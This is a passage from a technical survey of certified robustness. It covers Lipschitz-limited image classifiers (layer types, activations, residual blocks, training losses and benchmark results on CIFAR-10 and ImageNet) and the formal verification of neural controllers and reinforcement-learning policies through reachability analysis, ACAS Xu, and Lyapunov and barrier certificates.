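Lai and colleagues compared layer types by swapping only the main convolutional layers of one architecture. They trained on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a generative model. LOT is another orthogonal layer.

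| Layer | Number of layers | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary convolution, penalised for a large Lipschitz constant | 12 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| LOT | 2 | 85.7% | 76.4% |

The Cayley and LOT networks have fewer layers because deeper ones did not fit in memory. Penalised ordinary convolutions come within 0.2 points of the best orthogonal layer, so exact orthogonality adds very little once training controls the Lipschitz constant in some way. Training may also produce nearly orthogonal weights by itself. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) points to experiments in which several 1-Lipschitz layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training, although they did not have to be.

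Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant lowers clean accuracy even when the limit is too loose to give useful certificates. Chiron and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a small residual network, to a clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10. With a Lipschitz limit of 4, clean accuracy was 78.2% and certified accuracy was 62.1%. With a limit of 128, certified accuracy fell to 0.8%, but clean accuracy rose only to 88.6%. The Lipschitz-limited networks also had a modified architecture, which may account for part of the gap in clean accuracy.

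### Activations

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that almost all certified models have replaced ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs. LipNeXt uses a simpler activation, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the neurons and leaves the others unchanged. With β = ½, it can do everything MaxMin does, because a rotation turns a pair (a, b) into (a − b, a + b)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of the two numbers.

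On CIFAR-10, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson measured a certified accuracy of 72.7% with MaxMin, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with absolute values throughout. These differences are small, and the comparison leaves out ReLU. The best evidence against ReLU is still the experiment by Anil and colleagues on high-dimensional cones, but it measured how well networks fit a function, not how many images they certify. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) presents a simple function that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU, MaxMin or absolute value failed to fit in training, while networks with an N-shaped activation succeeded. The paper adds that greater expressiveness does not obviously lead to higher certified accuracy.

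Researchers choose different components when they don't need a certificate. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained an ordinary network with ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using statistics of the training data. Their certified convolutional network uses MaxMin and reduces the image size by rearranging pixels instead of pooling them. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that certified models rarely use pooling, batch normalisation or attention, because these components have loose Lipschitz bounds or none at all. Selection pressure would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not measure the effect of any one component.

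### Residual blocks

An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if g preserves the direction of some input that it stretches the most. If g(x) = −x/2, for example, the block computes x/2, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. For twelve such blocks in a row, the product of the bounds is about 130, although the blocks together shrink every input.

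Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, made the residual branch g a single convolution and moved the activation after the sum x + g(x). The sum is then itself a convolution, so its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly, without the looseness of adding separate bounds for x and g(x). They called this architecture LiResNet and compared it with two alternatives of the same width, trained with the same loss. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

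| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Linear blocks beat ordinary residual blocks by 5 to 6.5 points. They also beat plain convolutions. Each linear block is equivalent to one convolution, so the two can compute exactly the same functions, and the gain over convolutions must come from easier training.

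Hu, Zou and colleagues note that large ordinary residual networks have higher clean accuracy than plain convolutional ones, but several papers on certified training found residual networks worse. Trockman and Kolter were among those who could not raise certified accuracy with them. Designers of certified models gave up the nonlinear branch, which left them with the same functions as plain convolutional networks, a design that others had largely abandoned. The linear shortcut is less specific to certification, since designers of ordinary networks such as RepVGG had already used shortcuts that merge into a convolution after training to make optimisation easier.

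### From convolutions to shifts

LipNeXt has no convolutions because of a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding, where the image wraps around at its edges. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson state that such a convolution, moving one pixel at a time, preserves the distance between any two images if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with that kernel only shifts the image by a fixed number of pixels and may reverse its sign.

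Averaging neighbouring pixels turns a row of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros, which erases the difference between that row and a blank one. In general, a convolution multiplies each frequency in the image's Fourier transform by its own number, and it preserves every distance only if all these numbers have size 1. This happens exactly when the kernel's squared entries add up to 1 and the kernel has zero correlation with every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with two or more non-zero entries fails the second condition. If a copy is shifted so that its first non-zero entry, reading row by row, lies on the original's last one, no other non-zero entries overlap. The correlation is then the product of these two entries, which is not zero.

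The last step fails if the kernel is so large that the shifted copy wraps around and overlaps the original elsewhere. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance. The published theorem omits this exception but still holds whenever the image is at least twice as wide and as high as the kernel, which is normal in practice.

The theorem covers only a single channel, so designers can still use convolutions that mix several channels. These can preserve distances with many non-zero entries, as Cayley and BRO layers do, but those layers need a lot of computation because they make a separate matrix orthogonal for every frequency. A LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and the activation. During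 training, the optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

On the same hardware, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, takes 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

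Without shifts, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%. But this experiment removes all communication between positions, so it doesn't show whether shifts work better than convolutions. The nearest comparison is between a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters and a BRONet with 68 million, which reach certified accuracies of 71.2% and 70.6%, but these networks also differ in their activations and optimisers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson cite work on ordinary networks in which parameter-free operations replaced single-channel convolutions and performance held up. The idea of using such a simple operation therefore came from ordinary networks, but shifts bring no clear gain there either.

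### Margin losses

Designers have also changed the training loss to get larger margins. GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an artificial class to the network's output. To score this class, GloRo takes each rival class's score, adds the most by which a perturbation within radius ε could close its gap to the predicted class, and keeps the highest total. Suppose the classes score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and a perturbation can close each gap by at most 0.3. The artificial class then scores 1.8, which is below 2.0, so the prediction is certified. Training treats the artificial class as another wrong answer, which rewards predictions that beat it.

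Only the closest rival class sets the artificial score, which is a problem when there are many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Hu, Zou and colleagues found that the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images during the first 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10 it changed for about 10%. Training against one rival could therefore undo progress against another.

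The EMMA loss raises the scores of all wrong classes during training. The increase for each class depends on the radius at which the network already certifies the image against that class, capped at ε. A wrong class that currently beats the right one gets no increase, so training concentrates on correct predictions first and on robustness later. EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 28.8% to about 30%, but lowered clean accuracy from 45.8% to 43.6%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

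Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-limited network cannot have large margins on every image, so training should not spend effort on images that already have them. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)ᵝ log p,

where p is the probability of the right class after the loss subtracts a fixed offset from its score, and T is a temperature. As the margin grows, p approaches 1 and the factor (1 − p)ᵝ shrinks towards zero. With β = 2, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. On ImageNet, this loss raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, it moved the smaller BRONet from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255, but from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255, as one would expect from a loss that neglects images with large margins.

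### Records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These results on CIFAR-10 use no generated or outside images. All certificates are for the ℓ2 norm.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
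| LiResNet with extra dense layers | 2023 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by almost twelve points in five years, and clean accuracy rose by ten. Nearly ten of the twelve points came while the number of parameters only tripled, from 21 to 64 million, so better design and training probably account for most of the progress. The ranking depends on the radius: AOL, whose layers rescale their weights and whose loss encourages large margins, still leads at 108/255 but has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

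On ImageNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues reported the first deterministic certificates in 2023, with 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, reaches 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. A separate model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. A perturbation of radius 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by less than one level out of 255.

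The number of classes seems to matter more for certified models than for ordinary ones. When Hu, Zou and colleagues went from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained LiResNet fell by about 10 points. With certified training at radius 1, clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30 points. They suggest that keeping a gap between every pair of classes gets harder as the number of classes grows. They also note that ImageNet contains wrong labels and images that show several objects.

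Some certificates may be less reliable than others. LiResNet estimates its Lipschitz constants with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radii too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in GloRo's reference code. The code certified a digit classifier on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its Lipschitz constant is valid only if the weights remain orthogonal after rounding.

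### More data

The networks of 2023 were too constrained to fit their training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks, at which point it still could not overfit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. By contrast, as LipNeXt grows beyond 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy keeps rising but its certified accuracy falls, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

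Prach and Lampert prove that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In their construction, every input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label is also an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, like a table of random answers. An ordinary learner uses the tiny coordinate and is always right. A robust learner can't rely on it, because a small perturbation erases it, and has to learn the table one entry at a time. For any number of training examples, the construction can include enough large coordinates that the table has at least 64 times as many entries as there are examples. Average robust accuracy then stays below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

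Real images have a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 images hardly vary along some directions, yet those directions alone are enough for high ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier has to do without that information. They also found that architectures built for certificates could fit the training images robustly, and could generalise well when robustness was not required, so they concluded that robust generalisation is the hard part. On this evidence, lack of data limits certified accuracy more than the architecture does.

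Certified accuracy grows roughly logarithmically with the amount of data. Brau and colleagues report a gain of five points per doubling. At that rate, each further five-point gain needs twice as many new images as the last.

Designers have turned to generated images instead. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10's training set and added its output to the training data. Their extended LiResNet reached 78.1% certified accuracy, eight points more than without generated images. Adding 4 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones doubled the training set more than six times. If generated images were as useful as new photographs, the logarithmic rule would predict a gain of about 30 points. The gain also relied partly on outside data, since the researchers discarded the worst fifth of the generated images using a classifier trained on 940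 million other pictures.

Generated data also makes accuracy increase with network size again. With these data, LipNeXt's certified accuracy rises from 79.2% at 256 million parameters to 81.7% at 512 million, and its clean accuracy rises from 88.2% to 92.7%. On ImageNet, a BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with 2 million generated images, reaches 40.7% certified accuracy, half a percentage point below the LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters trained without generated images.

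### Networks without certificates

The LipNeXt with 512 million parameters has about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the ordinary ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues, which has about 11 million parameters and was trained without generated images. On harder datasets, LipNeXt falls well behind ordinary classifiers. Its best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, is 63.6%, while the classifier that Hu, Leino and colleagues used as a filter reached 86% with only its last layer retrained. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57%, while the best ordinary classifiers, which are trained on much larger collections of images, exceed 90%.

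Adversarial training gives a closer comparison, because it also aims at robustness. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.0% and classified 61.9% of images correctly under attack. Their most robust Lipschitz-limited network had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and classified 53.0% correctly under attack. Both robustness figures come from attacks, so loose certificates do not explain why the Lipschitz-limited network was less accurate and less robust.

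The best CIFAR-10 classifier without a certificate keeps 74% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, according to Brau and colleagues. It was trained on 300 million generated images. The retuned interval-trained networks of Kaulen and colleagues reached about 35% certified accuracy at the same norm and radius, but they were much smaller and used no generated images. More data brings diminishing returns for classifiers without certificates too. A scaling law fitted to attack results predicts that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%, and reaching that level would take about a billion times as much computation as the 74% model used.

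Randomized smoothing can certify any architecture, so it separates the effect of certification from that of layer-by-layer bounds. Hu, Zou and colleagues concede that it certifies more ImageNet images than LiResNet at the same radius, but LiResNet is much faster, certifying all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. The pressure to drop nonlinear residual blocks and batch normalisation comes from wanting a fast, deterministic proof. Developers can keep both if they accept smoothing's slower certificates and small chance of error.

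### Imitation and scale

The leading models have related designs. BRONet and LipNeXt both build on LiResNet's layout, and LipNeXt also uses the EMMA loss and a training recipe from 2023. Hu, Leino and colleagues complain that earlier papers often tested new layers on benchmark architectures that were about five years old. A component that all the best models share may therefore have spread because one successful paper included it.

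A layer's benchmark record is hard to interpret because its apparent advantage can depend largely on the rest of the training recipe. In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues put a layer called SLL into their own architecture and measured 59.5% certified accuracy, against 66.9% for linear residual blocks. Two years later, Lai and colleagues repeated the swap with a newer loss and generated data, and the gap was only 1.3 points.

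The move to linear residual blocks is the best evidence of selection pressure among the four changes. A controlled experiment shows that it raises certified accuracy, while ordinary networks do better with the nonlinear branch that certified networks no longer have. The evidence for orthogonal weights is weaker, since penalised ordinary weights do almost as well, and nobody has tested MaxMin or shifts as directly.

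Layer-by-layer bounds put pressure on network design, but they do not seem to impose a fixed limit on accuracy close to present results, because some networks still improve as they grow. LiResNet levelled off at about 67% on CIFAR-10 once it had 30 blocks, but LipNeXt has kept improving with width. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0% by doubling the width twice, which took the network from 64 million to a billion parameters. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added another 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

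## Studies of controllers and reinforcement-learning policies

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. The state of the controlled system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds. A policy is a function that turns the state, or measurements of it, into an action. To certify a policy, a verifier usually has to bound the policy network together with a model of the physical system over many steps.

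A system's reachable set is the set of states it can occupy after a given number of steps. A common method encloses the states after one step in a box, then uses that box as the starting set for the next step. Any unreachable states in a box are therefore included in the next calculation.

### How looseness grows in a feedback loop

Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45° around the origin, and the starting states fill the square [−1, 1]². After one step, the true set is the same square rotated by 45°, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier keeps only that box, each further step widens it by another factor of √2. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, which has not grown, an error that control engineers call the wrapping effect.

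This is the same loss of cancellation that occurs in interval bound propagation (IBP), but across time steps instead of layers. A zonotope avoids this loss here because it keeps the dependence between the two coordinates. The square starts as (e₁, e₂) and becomes exactly (e₁ − e₂, e₁ + e₂)/√2 after one step and (−e₂, e₁) after two. With nonlinear physics or unstable ReLUs, however, a zonotope also picks up errors at every step.

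Contraction, where nearby states move closer together, can offset some of the growth in the over-approximation. If every rotation also shrinks the square by a factor of 0.8, then after ten steps the true set has 11% of its original width, but the box is 3.4 times as wide as at the start. The box shrinks only if the factor is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Boxes work even better for monotone systems, where raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step, as with the temperatures of connected rooms. The lowest and highest corners of the box always lead to the lowest and highest corners of the next one, so following these two corners gives the smallest possible box after any number of steps. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) adapts this idea to systems that are not monotone. It separates the influences that raise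 each variable from those that lower it, then tracks both corners together as one system with twice as many variables.

A strongly contracting loop can look unstable if the verifier bounds the physics and the policy separately. If the next state is x + u and the policy is u = −x/2, the state halves at every step, but adding separate intervals for x and u makes the bound 1.5 times as wide each time. The same error loosened the Lipschitz bound of the residual block x − x/2. Simplifying the loop to x/2 before bounding it removes the error. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) develops interval bounds that account for the interaction between the physics and a neural-network policy.

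The algebraic form of the equations also affects how tight the bounds are. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) compares two forms of the same function, one containing (x₁ + x₂)² and the other its expansion, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². With both inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the first form, which is exact, and [−2, 4] for the second. The paper also divides the input square into 1,024 equal parts, which raises the second form's lower bound to about −0.24.

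Splitting of this kind needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each axis into 32 parts makes 1,024 boxes for two variables and about a billion for six. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) also uses splitting to work backward from a given target to the starting states from which the system is certain to reach it. The verifier may leave out some of these states but must never include one from which the system might miss the target. Loose bounds can make it leave out all of them, and splitting can then recover a useful answer.

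### Training a policy on its reachable sets

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained policies with a loss computed from bounds on the reachable states. At every training iteration, they used CROWN's linear bounds to enclose these states in a box, one step at a time. The loss favoured small boxes that were near the goal and clear of obstacles.

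The main test system was a unicycle model, a vehicle with a position and a heading, controlled through its speed and turning rate. It had to travel from near (0, 1) to a goal around (7, 7) past two obstacles. The two policies tested were a neural network with three hidden layers and an affine policy, whose outputs are weighted sums of the state variables plus constants. In sampled runs the affine policy avoided the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one of them, so CROWN could not prove it safe. The network reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes stayed clear of both obstacles. The simpler policy was therefore harder to certify. This is only one comparison, and the two policies took different routes, but the network's flexibility evidently let training find a route that was easier to bound.

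Another experiment raised the training weight on the boxes' volume from 0.05 to 4. The two resulting policies behaved almost identically in sampled runs, but the higher weight produced much tighter boxes, which made the policy easier to verify.

Near the goal, the boxes often kept growing, so a further loss term was added to make them settle. With this term, the box for step 23 fitted inside the box for step 22, which proves that the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box once it is inside. That box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal measured 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

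Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a policy for a drone model with six state variables. The boxes bounding the drone's possible states avoided two obstacles for 20 steps. Each of these proofs covers one set of starting states and one arrangement of obstacles.

### When the task requires a choice

An invented example can test whether certification rules out policies that make sharp choices. A vehicle approaches an obstacle from a sideways position x between −1 and 1, and can steer once. It needs a steering command of −0.5 or less to pass on the left, or 0.5 or more to pass on the right. From the far left only a left turn clears the obstacle, and from the far right only a right turn does.

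A continuous policy that avoids the obstacle from both ends of the range of starting positions must pass through every steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 in between. If its Lipschitz constant is L, these values occupy a band of starting positions at least 1/L wide. From any position in that band, the vehicle steers too weakly and hits the obstacle. The band covers at least 50% of the starting positions for L = 1, 5% for L = 10 and 1% for L = 50.

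The specification "the vehicle gets past from every starting position" is false for every continuous policy, including every ReLU network. An exact verifier would refute it, so loose bounds do not cause this failure. The type of certificate can still affect how many positions fail. A developer who relies on Lipschitz bounds has a reason to keep L small, which widens the band. A developer who relies on interval bounds has no such reason. A clipped ramp with a slope of 50, like the ones in the three-point problem, leaves a band only 0.02 wide, and IBP is exact on every interval outside it.

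Repeated steering greatly narrows the band of starting positions from which the vehicle hits the obstacle. Suppose a vehicle at distance x from the centre line drifts away from it at speed L·x. Over a time T, this distance grows by a factor of e^(LT), so the vehicle hits an obstacle of half-width r only if it starts within r·e^(−LT) of the centre line. With L = 1 and T = 3, the band is 5% of the obstacle's width. It never disappears, because a vehicle that starts exactly on the centre line does not drift.

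Control theorists have proved related limits for other tasks. Roger Brockett showed in 1983 that continuous feedback can stabilise a system at a point only if nearby states and small controls can together produce every small enough velocity. A unicycle fails this test because it cannot slide sideways, so no continuous policy that depends only on the current state can reliably park it at a given position and heading.

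Switching avoids the problem in the obstacle example. A network can give the score x to "right" and −x to "left", with the vehicle making a full turn towards the side with the higher score. Both scores change slowly, but the steering jumps from one side to the other, so the vehicle gets past the obstacle from every starting position. If noisy measurements make the choice flip back and forth near the centre, the vehicle can remember its last choice and change it only when the other score leads by a set margin. A developer can also narrow the specification by excluding the central band or letting the vehicle brake there. If the left side is always open, the constant policy "steer left" is perfectly smooth and solves the task.

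### ACAS Xu

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses both switching and memory. It either reports that there is no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its networks score these five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. It uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes and were a proposed replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, whose size raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware.

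*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an exact solver to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Eight years later, Zhou and colleagues' verifier proved all 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark in about 150 seconds total, so loose bounds no longer prevent proofs for networks of this size.

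Choosing properties that amount to safety is harder. Katz and colleagues also tested whether "no conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and slow, and found that it could in 35 networks. This turned out to be acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' strong preference for repeating their previous advisory, which may lead them to keep advising a turn after the danger has passed.

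Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision results from a sequence of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the complete loop by working backwards from collisions. They found that the early prototype networks could allow a collision even when the sensors were perfect and the other aircraft flew in a straight line.

### Reinforcement learning with certified bounds

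In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the rewards it collects while acting. Researchers have adapted certified training to make these policies robust to small errors in their observations. The SA-MDP framework (2020) uses convex relaxations to penalise changes in the policy's output across all observations within the perturbation radius. RADIAL-RL (2021) computes its training loss from interval bounds on the policy's outputs.

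The certified reward is the reward that the agent is guaranteed to collect under any allowed perturbation. If the environment is deterministic and a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action at any step of a recorded episode, the agent will pass through the same states and collect the same reward. If a step remains unproved, the verifier has to follow every action the agent might take there. With 20 unproved steps and two possible actions at each, it may have to check up to about a million episodes. RADIAL-RL therefore introduced a measure that follows only the branch that looks worst at each step. This measure is much faster to compute but gives an estimate instead of a guarantee.

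Almost any perturbation slightly changes continuous actions, such as motor torques. The states then drift apart, and the verifier has to bound a reachable set and deal with wrapping. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on entire sets of perturbed inputs and could verify them for large perturbations. Policies trained on adversarial inputs improved only against the attack used in training. As with image classifiers, adversarial training alone did not make the networks easy to certify.

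Studies have to report ordinary and certified reward together, as with clean and certified accuracy. A policy that ignores its observations has a certified reward equal to its ordinary reward, but both may be very low.

### Lyapunov functions

With a Lyapunov function, a verifier can prove long-term behaviour without a long chain of boxes. The function gives every state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If this number falls at a steady rate from every state in a region, and the system cannot leave the region, the system converges to the target. The verifier has to check only one step, so errors do not build up over time, but it has to check that step from every state in the region. A proof usually certifies only part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target.

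Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the policy and the Lyapunov function together on certified bounds. They start with a grid of boxes covering the states of interest and keep splitting the boxes where the bounds are too loose. Earlier methods train on individual states that violate the Lyapunov condition and compute bounds only in the final verification. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method by Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) or, for the cart-pole, by Wu and colleagues (2023). A cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the quadrotor is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane.

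| System | State variables | Certified volume, earlier method | Certified volume, Shi and colleagues | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 2.2 min | 2.7 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor that estimates its state | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

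The certified region fills 88% of the box of states under study for the pendulum, 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1% for the eight-variable one. The decline is less steep in width than in volume, because volume multiplies the differences along each axis. A region that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box could still be 46% as wide as the box in every direction. The six-variable quadrotor's 16-fold gain in volume over the earlier method corresponds to a region about 60% wider in each direction. Shi and colleagues also used a different loss term to enlarge the region, so training on bounds may not account for the whole gain.

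The last column gives times for a verifier that reuses the boxes from training. Without them, verifying the three smaller systems took longer (144 seconds for the six-variable quadrotor) but was still faster than with the earlier methods. For the six-variable quadrotor, training began with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million, and the bounds proved the condition on 96% of these without further splitting. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the verifier had to examine another 2.7 billion cases, and it did not finish within 12 hours when run without the training boxes. Shi and colleagues warn that, because the method splits the state variables, verification may become impossible as their number grows.

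Better verifiers can certify somewhat more. Zhou and colleagues tried two quadrotor proofs with a limit of three days each. α,β-CROWN alone finished neither. With the tightest version of their technique for shrinking the input boxes, it finished one in 22 hours and the other, which covered a larger region, in 29 hours.

The 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, included two sets of similar problems. In one set, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties of a quadrotor controller, while PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none. These problems use a small ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so the proofs apply to the approximation. The other set concerns safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers proved all six true properties, but SuperSimple, which does no splitting, proved none.

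A camera supplies thousands of inputs, far too many to split one by one. Another competition benchmark avoids this problem by placing an image generator in front of the controller of a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Verifiers must prove that the controller's output stays close to that of a much simpler, piecewise-linear model, which engineers can then analyse in its place. α,β-CROWN proved all 59 true properties, and SuperSimple proved 14. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

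Certified regions can also be smaller than the true ones. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. In a numerical check, the Lyapunov function also decreased at states outside the certified region, which suggests that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers. The decrease does not prove this, because the system might leave those states before the ball settles.

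### Lipschitz limits and the shape of the certified region

A Lyapunov function can itself favour certain regions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, test several architectures for it. They found particular advantages for one called a PLNet, which computes

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the target is at 0 and the network G magnifies every distance by at least μ and at most ν. V is therefore positive away from the target by design, and the verifier only has to check that it falls.

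The same limits restrict the shape of the certified region, the set of states where V is below some value c. This region contains the ball of radius √(2c)/ν around the target and lies inside the ball of radius √(2c)/μ, so it can extend at most ν/μ times as far in one direction as in another. Suppose ν/μ = 2 and the true region of attraction is an ellipse that extends 10 units from the target along one axis and 1 unit along the other. The certified region can then extend at most 2 units in any direction. A larger ratio allows longer, thinner regions. The restriction applies to the Lyapunov function, so it affects the policy only indirectly.

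One verification method uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to determine which ReLUs need a binary variable in an exact encoding of the networks, so loose intervals only make verification slower. But the method represents the physics with linear bounds from α,β-CROWN, and if these are too loose, it can fail to prove a true property.

The proof also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target. The required decrease approaches zero there, so even a small error in the bounds can exceed it, as at the decision boundary in the three-point problem. By itself, the proof shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it converges to it.

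Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy network to imitate a linear controller, because training the policy and the Lyapunov function together from random weights often fails. This starting point may explain some of the resemblance between certified policies and simple ones.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves only that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function h that is positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, such that the system can never leave the region where h is zero or more. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it does not require the system to settle anywhere.

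If h is a ReLU network, it has bends where its slope is undefined, and some verifiers over-approximate the possible slopes there. This can make them reject valid certificates. Take a system in which x always increases at a speed of 1, and the function

h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) − x.

This equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, and the system never leaves the region x ≥ 0. But at x = 0, both ReLUs are at their bend. A method that lets each ReLU's slope vary independently between 0 and 1 computes that the slope of h lies between −1 and 3. It therefore cannot rule out that h is falling at the boundary, and it rejects the certificate.

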